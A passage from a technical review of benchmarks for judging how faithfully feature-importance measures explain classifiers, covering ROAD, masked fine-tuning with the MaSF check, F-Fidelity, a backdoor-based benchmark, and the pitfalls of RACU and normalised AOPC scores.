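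The evidence for agreement between removal orders is weaker. On Food 101, the new fill improved the correlation between them with retraining, but without retraining the correlation fell from 0.32 to −0.03. ROAD doesn't retrain, so the second result applies to it, and in this test the two orders gave unrelated rankings on the larger photographs. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on Food 101 were often very close, so small differences could change the ranking. This may explain the low correlation, but it also means that a ranking based on those curves is unreliable.

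It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from hiding the mask. Rong and colleagues tried a third fill on CIFAR-10, produced by a generative adversarial network trained to complete images, and it was the hardest of the three to detect. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, this fill should have produced the most consistent rankings. But the correlation between the two removal orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it. The network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and worked poorly when many pixels were missing, so artefacts may have offset the benefit of hiding the mask.

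With constant fill and no retraining, the two removal orders still disagreed almost completely on CIFAR-10 (0.01). The original model had never seen the masks in training, so it could not have learned which holes go with which class. A network may recognise some silhouettes without extra training, but distribution shift is a more likely explanation here. Noisy linear imputation reduces both leakage and shift, so the correlations can't separate the two effects.

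### What ROAD leaves unsolved

Rankings can match even when the curves differ. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing half the pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients.

| Removal order and model | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, retrained model | 74.95 | 67.52 |
| Most relevant first, original model | 14.67 | 45.63 |
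| Least relevant first, retrained model | 81.34 | 81.31 |
| Least relevant first, original model | 57.59 | 80.97 |

The new fill almost eliminates the need for retraining when the least relevant pixels are removed first, but when the most relevant are removed first, the original model is still 22 points behind the retrained one. Some of this gap may be due to distribution shift, and some to the retrained model learning to use pixels that the original ignored. Area scores would differ greatly between the two versions of the test, even if both ranked the importance measures in much the same order.

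Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that ROAD still causes distribution shift and that retraining changes the model under test. A better fill reduces the shift but does not remove it.

Hiding the mask also makes the removal less complete. If an importance measure correctly picks out one decisive pixel in an area of similar pixels, the fill puts back nearly the same value and accuracy hardly changes. ROAD therefore tests regions better than single pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that it also remains sensitive to blurred masks. The fill has no direct equivalent for text, because a value halfway between two neighbouring pixels is usually a reasonable guess, but there is no word halfway between, for example, "the" and "was".

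Agreement between the two removal orders is only indirect evidence that a benchmark works. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that one measure may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones, so the orders should then disagree. A benchmark could also be consistent because it makes the same mistake in both orders.

Researchers still use ROAD as a check on leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies it to three ImageNet classifiers and reports results for both removal orders and the gap between them. Its new measure had the largest gap on all three classifiers, but was the best on only one when the most relevant pixels were removed first. The paper describes a "fixed imputer". If that means a constant fill value, the test leaves out the part of ROAD that hides the mask. Results labelled "ROAD" are comparable only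 if they use the same fill.

Another solution is to choose masks that don't depend on the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into square patches, remove one patch at a time and record how far the model's output for the correct class falls. They then check whether the patches that caused the largest falls also have the highest total importance scores. The set of removals is the same for every image, so the mask information is exactly zero and a constant fill can't leak the class.

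The model is first fine-tuned on ImageNet with one random patch missing from half the training images. This hardly changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images, which went from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that even one missing patch had caused considerable distribution shift. The same fine-tuned model can be used to test any number of importance measures.

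Fine-tuning for this approach took about seven hours, and the test doesn't measure how well pixels are ranked within a patch. It also removes only one patch at a time, so it can underrate redundant patches, just as leave-one-out does with redundant words.

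## Replacing repeated retraining, 2023 to 2025

ROAR trains new models for every importance measure it tests, and those models may not rely on the same features as the original. ROAD skips the retraining, but the images it gives the model are still somewhat unlike the training data. Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers instead trained a model once on randomly masked inputs, so that it learned to handle missing features, and then used it to test every importance measure. If people also use that model in practice, the results apply to it directly.

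### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues call such a model a faithfulness measurable model. They make one by changing how they fine-tune RoBERTa for a classification task.

1. Divide each batch of training texts in half and leave one half unmasked.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 100%, and mask each token with that probability.
3. Train the model on the whole batch.
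4. After each pass through the training data, measure performance on an intact copy and a randomly masked copy of the validation texts. At the end, keep the version of the model that did best on the two copies combined.

The unmasked half preserves the model's ordinary performance. Drawing the rate uniformly makes the model equally familiar with light and heavy masking, since the probability that exactly $k$ of a text's $n$ tokens are masked is the same for every $k$:

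$$P(k) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}\,dr = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A 20-token review is as likely to have 18 masked tokens as three. At the fixed 15% rate common in pretraining, it would practically never have 18.

Random masks also prevent one form of class leakage. Their positions don't depend on the label, so the model can't learn to infer the label from them. The label can still affect which words are masked during testing, because the published algorithm, like Recursive ROAR, computes importance for the correct label.

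Madsen and colleagues tried the method on 16 datasets, with five training runs for each. On average, masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on intact texts, though it needed about twice as many passes through the data. Training only on masked texts did reduce it, and those runs often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning also failed in up to three of the five runs on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 with the larger version of RoBERTa (355 million parameters). The averages leave out the failed runs, so the finding of no loss applies only to runs that succeeded.

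After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could not handle heavy masking. When every token was masked, it did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. After masked fine-tuning, it did about as well as that rule, which is roughly the best result to expect when only the length of the text remains.

### Checking that masked texts look familiar

A model trained on random masks might still find the masks chosen by an importance measure strange. With the uniform rate, the chance of masking one particular set of $k$ tokens and no others is

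$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

The chance that a random training mask hides exactly two particular words in a 20-token review is 1 in 3,990, and for 51 particular words in a long hospital note it is effectively zero. The model therefore has to generalise from the masks it saw in training, so Madsen and colleagues check whether it does.

MaSF is a statistical test that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text. It first runs the model on randomly masked validation texts and records the largest value of each activation across the tokens, which shows the normal range for that activation. It then runs the model on a text masked according to an importance measure and calculates how unusual each activation is.

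With thousands of activations, some will look unusual by chance. About ten in every 1,000 should have a p-value below 0.01 even if nothing is wrong. MaSF therefore accounts for the number of p-values when it combines them. Within each layer it uses Simes's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of values, the second smallest by half that number, and so on, and keeps the smallest result. A single activation with a p-value of 0.001 among 1,000 gives a combined value of at most 1, which is no cause for concern. If 100 activations have p-values of 0.001 or less, the combined value is at most 0.01. MaSF then combines the results across layers, and finally across all the test texts.

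The masked texts consistently passed at the 5% level after masked fine-tuning. They did not after ordinary fine-tuning, although BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions about a passage, was a partial exception. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few for the model to lose its ability to handle mask tokens. A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at a masking ratio of 100% even after masked fine-tuning. They attribute these failures to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data, since performance at that ratio was as expected.

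Passing the check means only that the test found no sign of unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can prove there are none. Still, ROAR's users had assumed without testing that their retrained models handled masked inputs properly.

### Measuring faithfulness with one model

The test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining, so the rankings in every round explain the same model. Each task requires five fine-tuned models, one for each run, no matter how many importance measures the test compares. Recursive ROAR would need 45 models for each measure.

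With the smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuning on Diabetes took 94 minutes on one graphics processor, and measuring performance on the masked test set took about a minute. Computing importance takes most of the remaining time. For the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, it took about half an hour with the gradient and 25 hours with leave-one-out, which runs the model once for every token. Only the test texts need explanations, whereas ROAR also needs them for the training texts.

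The table gives RACU scores for RoBERTa-base, in per cent. Signed measures can score above 100% because they can push the model towards a wrong answer. The "Beam search" method looks directly for the most damaging order of masking.

| Task | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, unsigned | Leave-one-out, unsigned | Integrated Gradients, signed | Leave-one-out, signed | Beam search, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
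| SST2 | 40.4 | 45.3 | 54.9 | 105.6 | 171.3 | 187.3 |
| BoolQ | 50.1 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 118.3 | 323.1 | 261.4 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 62.3 | 73.6 | 113.5 | 186.6 | 205.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 136.3 | 136.0 | 139.2 |
| IMDB | 47.8 | 35.4 | 39.8 | 77.3 | 130.7 | not run |
| Anemia | 62.1 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 161.8 | 165.2 | not run |
| Diabetes | 91.8 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 115.8 | 193.4 | not run |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that measures based on masking, such as leave-one-out and beam search, are consistently the most faithful, but this holds only for the signed versions. Among unsigned measures, leave-one-out leads on short texts, while the plain gradient does better on the longer documents of IMDB, Anemia and Diabetes. On Anemia and Diabetes, the two hospital tasks, the 95% intervals for the gradient and leave-one-out don't overlap. One possible reason for the gradient's advantage is redundancy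 in the long notes.

Leave-one-out may also have an advantage in this test because both mask tokens and observe the output. Model size also affects the scores. On BoolQ, the gradient's score fell from 50.1% to 24.8% with the larger RoBERTa, while unsigned leave-one-out fell only from 65.2% to 58.0%.

The scores are often much higher than under Recursive ROAR. The most striking increase is for Integrated Gradients on bAbI-3, from −27.9% to 100.9%. Higher scores don't make a benchmark more accurate, though Madsen and colleagues present the increase as a strength of their approach. The increase does make it less likely that Integrated Gradients is simply bad at explaining RoBERTa on this task. Class leakage may have lowered the earlier score. Masked fine-tuning may also have produced a model that is easier to explain, since research on images had found that gradients behave better in models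 trained to be robust.

They could not separate these explanations by running the same test on an ordinarily fine-tuned model, because that model can't handle the masks. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gradient explains ordinary RoBERTa classifiers as well as it explains these. A model fine-tuned on text that often has words masked may learn to rely on several clues where an ordinary model relies on one.

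This limits who can use the method. An organisation that plans to deploy a new classifier can fine-tune it this way, test the explanations and deploy the same model. An organisation that already has a classifier in use has to replace it with the fine-tuned model or accept that the test applies to a different model from the one it uses.

### Optimising an explanation for the score

Because the test takes little computation, it can also help produce explanations. Madsen and colleagues do this with beam search, adapted from Zhou and Shah (2023). The search starts from the intact text, tries masking each token in turn, and keeps the ten choices that most lower the model's output for the correct label. It then tries masking each remaining token in each of those ten, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the whole text is masked. The explanation is the order in which the best sequence masked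 the tokens.

The number of model runs in beam search grows with the square of the text's length. With a beam of ten sequences, a 20-token review needs up to about 4,000 runs, and a 510-token note up to 2.6 million. On bAbI-2, beam search took almost 21 hours, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out and two minutes for the gradient. Madsen and colleagues did not run it on the four datasets with the longest texts.

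Beam search usually gets the highest score, but on BoolQ signed leave-one-out beats it by 62 points. Madsen and colleagues point out that beam search is an approximation, since it keeps only ten sequences at each step. The gap may also arise because the search looks for large falls in the model's output on each text, while the BoolQ score depends on how many answers are wrong, and a large fall doesn't always change the answer.

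It is debatable whether the test can still be used to evaluate a method that was built to do well on it. If faithfulness simply means that masking the top-ranked tokens damages performance, then the score is itself the goal, and there is nothing wrong with searching for the tokens that do the most damage. Beam search does this more directly than a gradient does.

But the score is only an indirect measure of what the model used, and a search can exploit its errors. Suppose 1% of the masked versions of a review confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the missing words. A gradient method would produce such a version only by chance. A search through 4,000 versions would include about 40 of them and rank them highly because the output drops so far. The check for unfamiliar inputs helps, but it tests the masked texts as a group and might miss errors that leave the activations looking normal.

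A high score for beam search is therefore weak evidence that it explains the model better than leave-one-out does. A separate test could help settle this, such as checking whether beam search finds a planted word known to decide the label. The beam search score is still useful for comparison, because it shows how much damage some order of masking can do to that model. A measure that scores far below it has clearly missed a higher-scoring order, whether or not that order is the right explanation.

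### F-Fidelity

Madsen and colleagues train their model to cope with any amount of masking, whereas *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) limits the masking to an amount the model can easily learn to handle. The paper, published at ICLR in 2025, tests the method on images, sensor recordings and text.

They first copy the original model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random. The importance measure then selects the top $s$ of an input's $n$ features. Instead of removing all of them, the test removes a random sample whose size is

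$$\min(0.5\,s,\; 0.1\,n)$$

It repeats this with 50 random samples. The score is the copy's accuracy on intact inputs minus its average accuracy on masked inputs, so a higher score is better. A companion test samples from the features outside the top $s$, for which a good ranking should produce only a small drop in accuracy.

A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the test never removes more than 102. It removes 25 of the top 51 pixels when $s$ is 51, and 102 of the top 512 when $s$ is 512. The test can therefore evaluate large selections without blanking out half the picture. However, it may miss a group of redundant pixels, because the sample usually leaves some of them in place.

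Masking a small share of the pixels can cause distribution shift. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, setting a random 10% of the pixels to zero lowered the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0%. However, fine-tuning lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on intact pictures from 50.3% to 46.9%.

#### A test with explanations of known quality

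Zheng and colleagues tested whether a benchmark ranks explanations correctly by deliberately making some explanations worse. They started with a standard importance measure and, for the pictures, mixed in random noise at levels of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. A reliable benchmark should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. They compared F-Fidelity with three alternatives: removing all the selected features without retraining, ROAR, and R-Fidelity, an earlier method that removes random samples but has no fine-tuning and no 10% limit.

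The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark's ranking and the correct one when the benchmark removes the most relevant features. The signs are set so that 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 means a completely reversed one. Each figure combines the results for selections of 5% to 95% of the features. PAM is a set of motion-sensor recordings.

| Data and model | Starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
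|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional network | Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With only six versions, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so a value of 0.6 reflects several mistakes. ROAR's −0.99 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 means it ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, with noisier ones looking better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that class leakage and trouble with training may explain ROAR's poor results. Leakage is plausible here because Grad-CAM highlights broad regions whose outlines may reveal the class, and noise breaks up those outlines.

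But that can't be the whole explanation, because plain removal also got this case backwards. Its model had never trained on the masks, so it couldn't have learned what their shapes meant. Scattered holes may disturb the network more than one compact hole does.

When the benchmarks removed the least relevant features instead, all four ranked the image explanations correctly. On Boiler, a dataset of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, explanations were harder to rank this way than by removing the most relevant features. With a recurrent network, the correlations were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

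R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in four of the table's five rows, so much of the improvement over ROAR seems to come from removing random samples. Fine-tuning and the 10% limit help mainly in the difficult cases, and the experiments change both at once.

The "correct" order also assumes that the original explanation was better than random, since otherwise noise would not make it worse. Some standard measures did worse than random in the photograph experiments by Hooker and colleagues, and noise would improve their scores. The good results with the least relevant features removed suggest that the starting explanations contained real information. But telling a clean heatmap from one with 40% noise is easier than comparing two importance measures of similar quality, which is what people usually want from a benchmark.

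#### Results on text and the size of an explanation

Zheng and colleagues tested a small LSTM and a small transformer on text, where plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity. They did not include ROAR. On the sentiment task SST2, masking 10% of the tokens lowered the LSTM's accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.8%. They recommend plain removal for models that tolerate masking.

This need not contradict the finding that ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa handles masked text badly, because the two experiments measured different things. Plain removal can still rank six very different explanations correctly even if all its performance curves fall too fast and the areas are therefore wrong. The models and the amounts of masking also differed.

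Zheng and colleagues also propose using F-Fidelity to estimate how many features matter. As the selection size $s$ grows past the number of important features, the random sample includes more unimportant ones and the score starts to drop. They prove this for an idealised case in which features fall into distinct levels of importance and the ranking is correct. But with their default settings, the proof gives the exact turning point only if the most important level covers at least 20% of the input. If five words matter in a 100-word review, the proof shows only that the score is falling once the selection exceeds 20 words.

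F-Fidelity needs one extra round of fine-tuning for each model, but it still tests the fine-tuned copy instead of the original. Zheng and colleagues report that the two models' predictions on intact inputs agree closely, and that training with heavier masking reduces the agreement. Close agreement is reassuring, but the models could still use different features, for example if one recognises a bird by its beak and the other by its wings.

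### Planting a backdoor

Yang and colleagues rate benchmarks on four criteria. A benchmark should avoid retraining the model, avoid testing it on unfamiliar inputs, provide a way to verify the correct explanation, and produce a score that responds to errors in the explanation. Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for partial success. ROAR gets 2 out of 4, ROAD 2.5, and their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5. These ratings are their judgements of the designs, not experimental results.

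BackX is a five-step benchmark that uses a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, someone might add a small yellow square to some training pictures and label them all "cat". The trained model still recognises ordinary pictures but calls a dog with a yellow square a cat.

1. Retrain an ordinary model on data that includes pictures with the trigger.
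2. Give the model pictures with the trigger and record its predictions.
3. Use an importance measure to explain those predictions.
4. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the pixels from the same picture without the trigger.
5. Score the importance measure on the result.

If the measure ranks the yellow square first, step 4 restores the original dog image and the prediction should return to "dog". If it highlights the dog's face instead, restoring those pixels changes nothing and the trigger stays in place. Using real pixels avoids the strange patches that a constant fill leaves. The retraining happens before the test, so the model being explained also produces the score.

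The trigger's position is a good but imperfect guide to the correct explanation. A model might learn to respond to just one corner of the square, and a faithful measure would then rank the other corners low. Some backdoor attacks blend a faint pattern into the whole picture or warp it slightly, so no small group of pixels is clearly the right answer. Yang and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier trigger-based benchmark for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction.

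A harder problem is whether the results apply to ordinary models. As with planted words, a measure that finds the trigger may still miss subtler evidence, such as fur, ears and background. Madsen and colleagues also object to tests with planted words because, if faithfulness depends on the model and the task, a result for a model with a planted signal doesn't automatically apply to one without it.

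Failure on such a test is more informative than success. If a measure can't find a yellow square that fully determines the answer, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence, at least in similar networks. The results also apply directly to using heatmaps to look for backdoors, which is exactly what the benchmark tests.

### Generative language models

RoBERTa is a masked language model, so it was pretrained with mask tokens. After fine-tuning, it outputs one of a fixed set of labels. Most chatbots use causal language models, which generate text one token at a time and usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues therefore leave these models to future work, though they propose several ways to adapt the method.

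- Add a mask token and hide random parts of the input during training, while the model still learns to generate the same output. This could be part of fine-tuning or a separate stage before it.
- For classification, convert the causal model into a masked one.
- Tell a model that follows instructions that some of its input has been redacted, and put the word "REDACTED" in place of the missing text. Madsen and colleagues used this wording in a 2024 study of how chatbots explain their own answers.

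The last option needs no training, so people who can only send prompts to a model could use it. But they could not use MaSF to check whether the redacted prompts look familiar to the model, because MaSF needs the model's activations. The model might also react to the instruction itself, for instance by refusing to answer because information is missing. Performance would then fall even if the redacted words had not affected the original answer.

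Generated text is also hard to score. Madsen and colleagues say that the method needs only some measure of performance, and suggest ROUGE or BLEU, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. These scores can fall when the model gives the same answer in different words. If masking a polite phrase in the prompt changed "The meeting is on Tuesday" to "It takes place Tuesday", the overlap would drop, and the phrase would look important to the content even though it affected only the style.

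A generated answer also contains many predictions, and each token may depend on different parts of the prompt. A single ranking for the whole answer mixes these predictions, while a separate ranking for every token multiplies the computation. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, leave-one-out needs 1,000 extra runs to score the answer as written. Recomputing the ranking after each 10% of masking raises the total to about 5,500, with fewer runs in each round as fewer tokens remain. According to Madsen and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues (2021) had already applied a similar training idea to causal models, but to find a small set of important tokens instead of ranking the whole input.

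## What a single area score hides, 2022 to 2025

Performance curves with very different shapes can get the same RACU. The table adds two invented curves to the earlier worked example.

| Masking ratio | Random baseline | Steady fall | Early fall and rise | Late fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
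| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three curves have a RACU of 43.9%. They share their endpoints and the steps are equal, so the area depends only on the sum of the gaps below the baseline at 25%, 50% and 75%. That sum is 0.43 for each curve.

The shape of the curve matters when people are shown only the top-ranked words. Masking the top quarter of the words lowers accuracy to its level on fully masked texts with the "early fall" measure, but no more than masking random words does with the "late fall" measure. If the test stopped at 25%, RACU would be 46.7% for the early fall, 20.0% for the steady fall and zero for the late fall.

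The rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is a possible sign of class leakage. If the curve had stayed at 0.50, the measure would have scored 79.6% instead of 43.9%. Leakage could therefore have lowered the score by almost 36 points, which nobody could tell from the score alone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* acknowledges that its summary scores would have hidden the leakage without the published curves.

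In the same curves, performance tended to drop most at masking ratios of 10% or 20%, particularly on the bAbI tasks and, for the BiLSTM, on Diabetes. The paper concludes that the measures rank the most important tokens well and become noisy further down. But if only a few words decide the answer, even a perfect ranking produces an early drop followed by a flat curve. Madsen and colleagues suspect that Diabetes and bAbI-2 are tasks of this kind, because unsigned measures scored around 90% or more on them. Either way, once a curve reaches the bottom, it provides no evidence about the order of the remaining tokens.

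### When the normaliser is small

RACU's normaliser depends on how far performance falls at a masking ratio of 100%. On SNLI, performance doesn't fall very far even at that ratio, because the test masks only the first sentence of each pair and leaves the second visible.

| Performance on SNLI | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Intact examples | 78% | 91% |
| First sentence fully masked | 67% | 71% |
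| Always predicting the most common label | 34% | 34% |

The second sentence is evidently a good predictor by itself, so masking can lower the BiLSTM's performance by only 11 points and RoBERTa's by only 20. On the film review task SST, full masking lowers RoBERTa's performance by 61 points.

If the random baseline fell in a straight line, the normaliser would be half of the total drop, or 5.5 points for the BiLSTM and 10 for RoBERTa. Integrated Gradients' score of −13.9% on the BiLSTM would then mean that it left performance an average of 0.8 points higher than random masking did. Its score of 56.7% on RoBERTa would mean that it left performance an average of 5.7 points lower. The difference in sign is real, but the 70.6-point difference in RACU comes from a difference of only about 6.5 points in performance.

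A small normaliser also magnifies errors. With the same straight baselines, a one-point error in the average gap would change RACU by 18 points for the BiLSTM on SNLI, 10 points for RoBERTa on SNLI and 3 points for RoBERTa on SST. As performance on fully masked inputs approaches performance on intact ones, the normaliser approaches zero and the score can take almost any value. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* predicts "chaotic values" in such cases, which a wide confidence interval should reveal.

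That warning sign is missing on SNLI, where no interval extends more than 6.7 points from its score. SNLI has almost 550,000 training examples and 9,824 test examples, which probably keeps random variation low. An interval can therefore be narrow even when the normaliser is small, so it helps to publish performance on intact and fully masked inputs beside each score.

The normaliser also depends on how researchers measure performance. If two labels are equally common, a model that always predicts the same one has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 33%. The Recursive ROAR scores for SST were based on macro-F1. Madsen and colleagues later used accuracy and a version of the dataset with eight times as many training examples. These changes may account for some of the difference between their scores and the earlier ones.

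### Signed and unsigned measures

Signed measures can score above 100% because they can mask the evidence for the correct label first and leave the evidence against it. In the worked example, an accuracy curve of 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 would give a RACU of 181.6%.

Madsen and colleagues found effects of this size on real tasks. On SST2, masking by signed leave-one-out lowered accuracy by an average of 51.6 points more than random masking did, for a RACU of 171.3%. These two figures imply a normaliser of about 30 points. Accuracy on fully masked reviews is about 51%, so accuracy must have averaged about 81% under random masking and about 30% under signed leave-one-out, which is worse than guessing.

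The highest possible score for a signed measure depends on how far performance can fall below its level on fully masked inputs. Performance can't fall below zero, so the limit is about 269% on SST2. On bAbI-2, which has more possible answers, guessing the most common one is right only 19% of the time, and the limit is about 164%. Signed leave-one-out therefore looks better on SST2 than on bAbI-2, where it scored 136.0%, but it achieved about 64% of the largest possible fall on SST2 and about 83% on bAbI-2. These limits are approximate, and there may be no ranking that reaches them, but they show why scores above 100% are hard to compare between tasks.

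Separating positive from negative evidence helps only if the signs are right. On SST2, input times gradient scored 23.5% in its unsigned version and −12.2% in its signed version. The sizes of its scores were informative, but using their signs made the ranking worse than random.

The area before division avoids this problem, but Madsen and colleagues warn against comparing it between models, since models differ in how much performance they have to lose. They leave readers to decide whether comparing signed with unsigned measures is fair. Comparing signed measures only with each other, on one model and one task, avoids both problems because the measures share a normaliser.

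### Rankings within the margin of error

Listing scores side by side can lead readers to rank the measures, even where the scores differ by less than their uncertainty. The table gives the Recursive ROAR scores for RoBERTa on two tasks where the 95% intervals are unusually wide. Each score is averaged over five training runs.

| Importance measure | Anemia | bAbI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) |
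| Input times gradient | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

On Anemia, the gradient has the highest score, but the three intervals overlap so much that no ranking is well supported. Input times gradient may even be worse than random masking. On bAbI-3, there is good evidence that Integrated Gradients is worse than the other two, because its interval doesn't overlap with theirs. The evidence that the gradient is better than input times gradient is much weaker.

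The wide intervals on bAbI-3 may come partly from differences between training runs. RoBERTa averaged 81% accuracy on the intact stories, but the interval runs from 61% to about 88%, so some runs probably learned the task much less well than others. A poorly trained model has less performance to lose, which also makes the normaliser smaller. On Anemia, RoBERTa's performance on intact notes hardly varied, so the variation must arise after masking begins. The task has only 4,262 training examples, which may make the retrained models less consistent.

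Madsen and colleagues report less variation with their masked fine-tuning than under Recursive ROAR, and suggest that class leakage had made the earlier curves unstable. But on SST2 and bAbI-2, where both studies score the same three unsigned measures, four of the six intervals are wider with masked fine-tuning.

If two measures score high on the same inputs and low on the same inputs, the difference between them may be far more certain than either score, so overlapping intervals don't prove that the measures are equally good. In a test on house prices by Hama and colleagues, Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, had an average score of 0.628 and Integrated Gradients 0.572. Each average had a standard error of more than 0.03, so the two could seem tied. But comparing them house by house gave an average difference of 0.057 with a standard error of only 0.007. RACU scores could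 be compared the same way within each training run. However, the house-price standard errors cover only variation between houses for a single trained model, while the RACU intervals also cover variation between models.

### Normalised AOPC

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which needs no retraining, also depends on both the model and the explanation. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC between models. Their paper, presented at the language processing conference ACL 2025, uses four small models to show why such comparisons can mislead. Each model takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1.0 on the intact input.

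- The linear model from the earlier AOPC example, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
- A linear model with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.
- An OR model, which adds 0.7 if at least one feature in a pair is present and 0.3 if at least one in another pair is present.
- An AND model, which adds the same amounts only if both features in a pair are present.

The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can achieve, excluding step zero. The last two columns are derived from the same models, with each model's output taken as its performance.

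| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random order after rescaling | RACU of the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights spread out | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Linear, one dominant weight | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.50 | 55% |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.33 | 26% |
| AND | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.67 | 31% |

The worst removal order for the AND model scores higher than the best order for the OR model, because removing one feature from a pair immediately breaks the AND, while the OR keeps working until both are gone. Comparing raw scores across the two models would therefore always favour explanations of the AND model, however bad they were.

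Normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, corrects for this by rescaling each score between the limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

In the paper's printed equation, the numerator subtracts the highest value, which would make every score zero or negative, but the paper's algorithm uses the version above. An AOPC of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for the first linear model, 0.45 for the second and 1 for the OR model. If the test removes the least relevant features first, a lower score is better, and the best possible score is 0.

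#### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC searches every possible order of removing a text's tokens. Edin and colleagues restrict this version to texts of up to 12 tokens, and a 12-token text has about 479 million orders. The search could take less computation, because the model's output depends only on which tokens are missing, not on the order of their removal. A 12-token text has only 4,096 different masked versions, so a program that stored each output would need at most 4,096 model runs.

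Beam search replaces the exact search for longer texts, running once for the highest limit and once for the lowest. The beam size starts at one and doubles until the limits barely change twice in a row. A beam of five was enough on most datasets. At that size, a 100-token text took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. Results for short texts were close to those of the exact search.

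AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam of 1,000, although its texts are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models' output on this dataset changes only when several words are removed together. If a beam search drops the right combination too early, the range between the limits is too narrow, and an importance measure could score above 1.

#### How the rankings changed

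The experiments used five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST2 for sentiment, AG-News for topics and SNLI for inference. The researchers used twelve public models for these tasks, with four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), and tested eight importance measures. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

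The next table gives Kendall's correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling. A value of 1 means that the order did not change.

| Dataset | Models, most relevant first | Measures, most relevant first | Models, least relevant first | Measures, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
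| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

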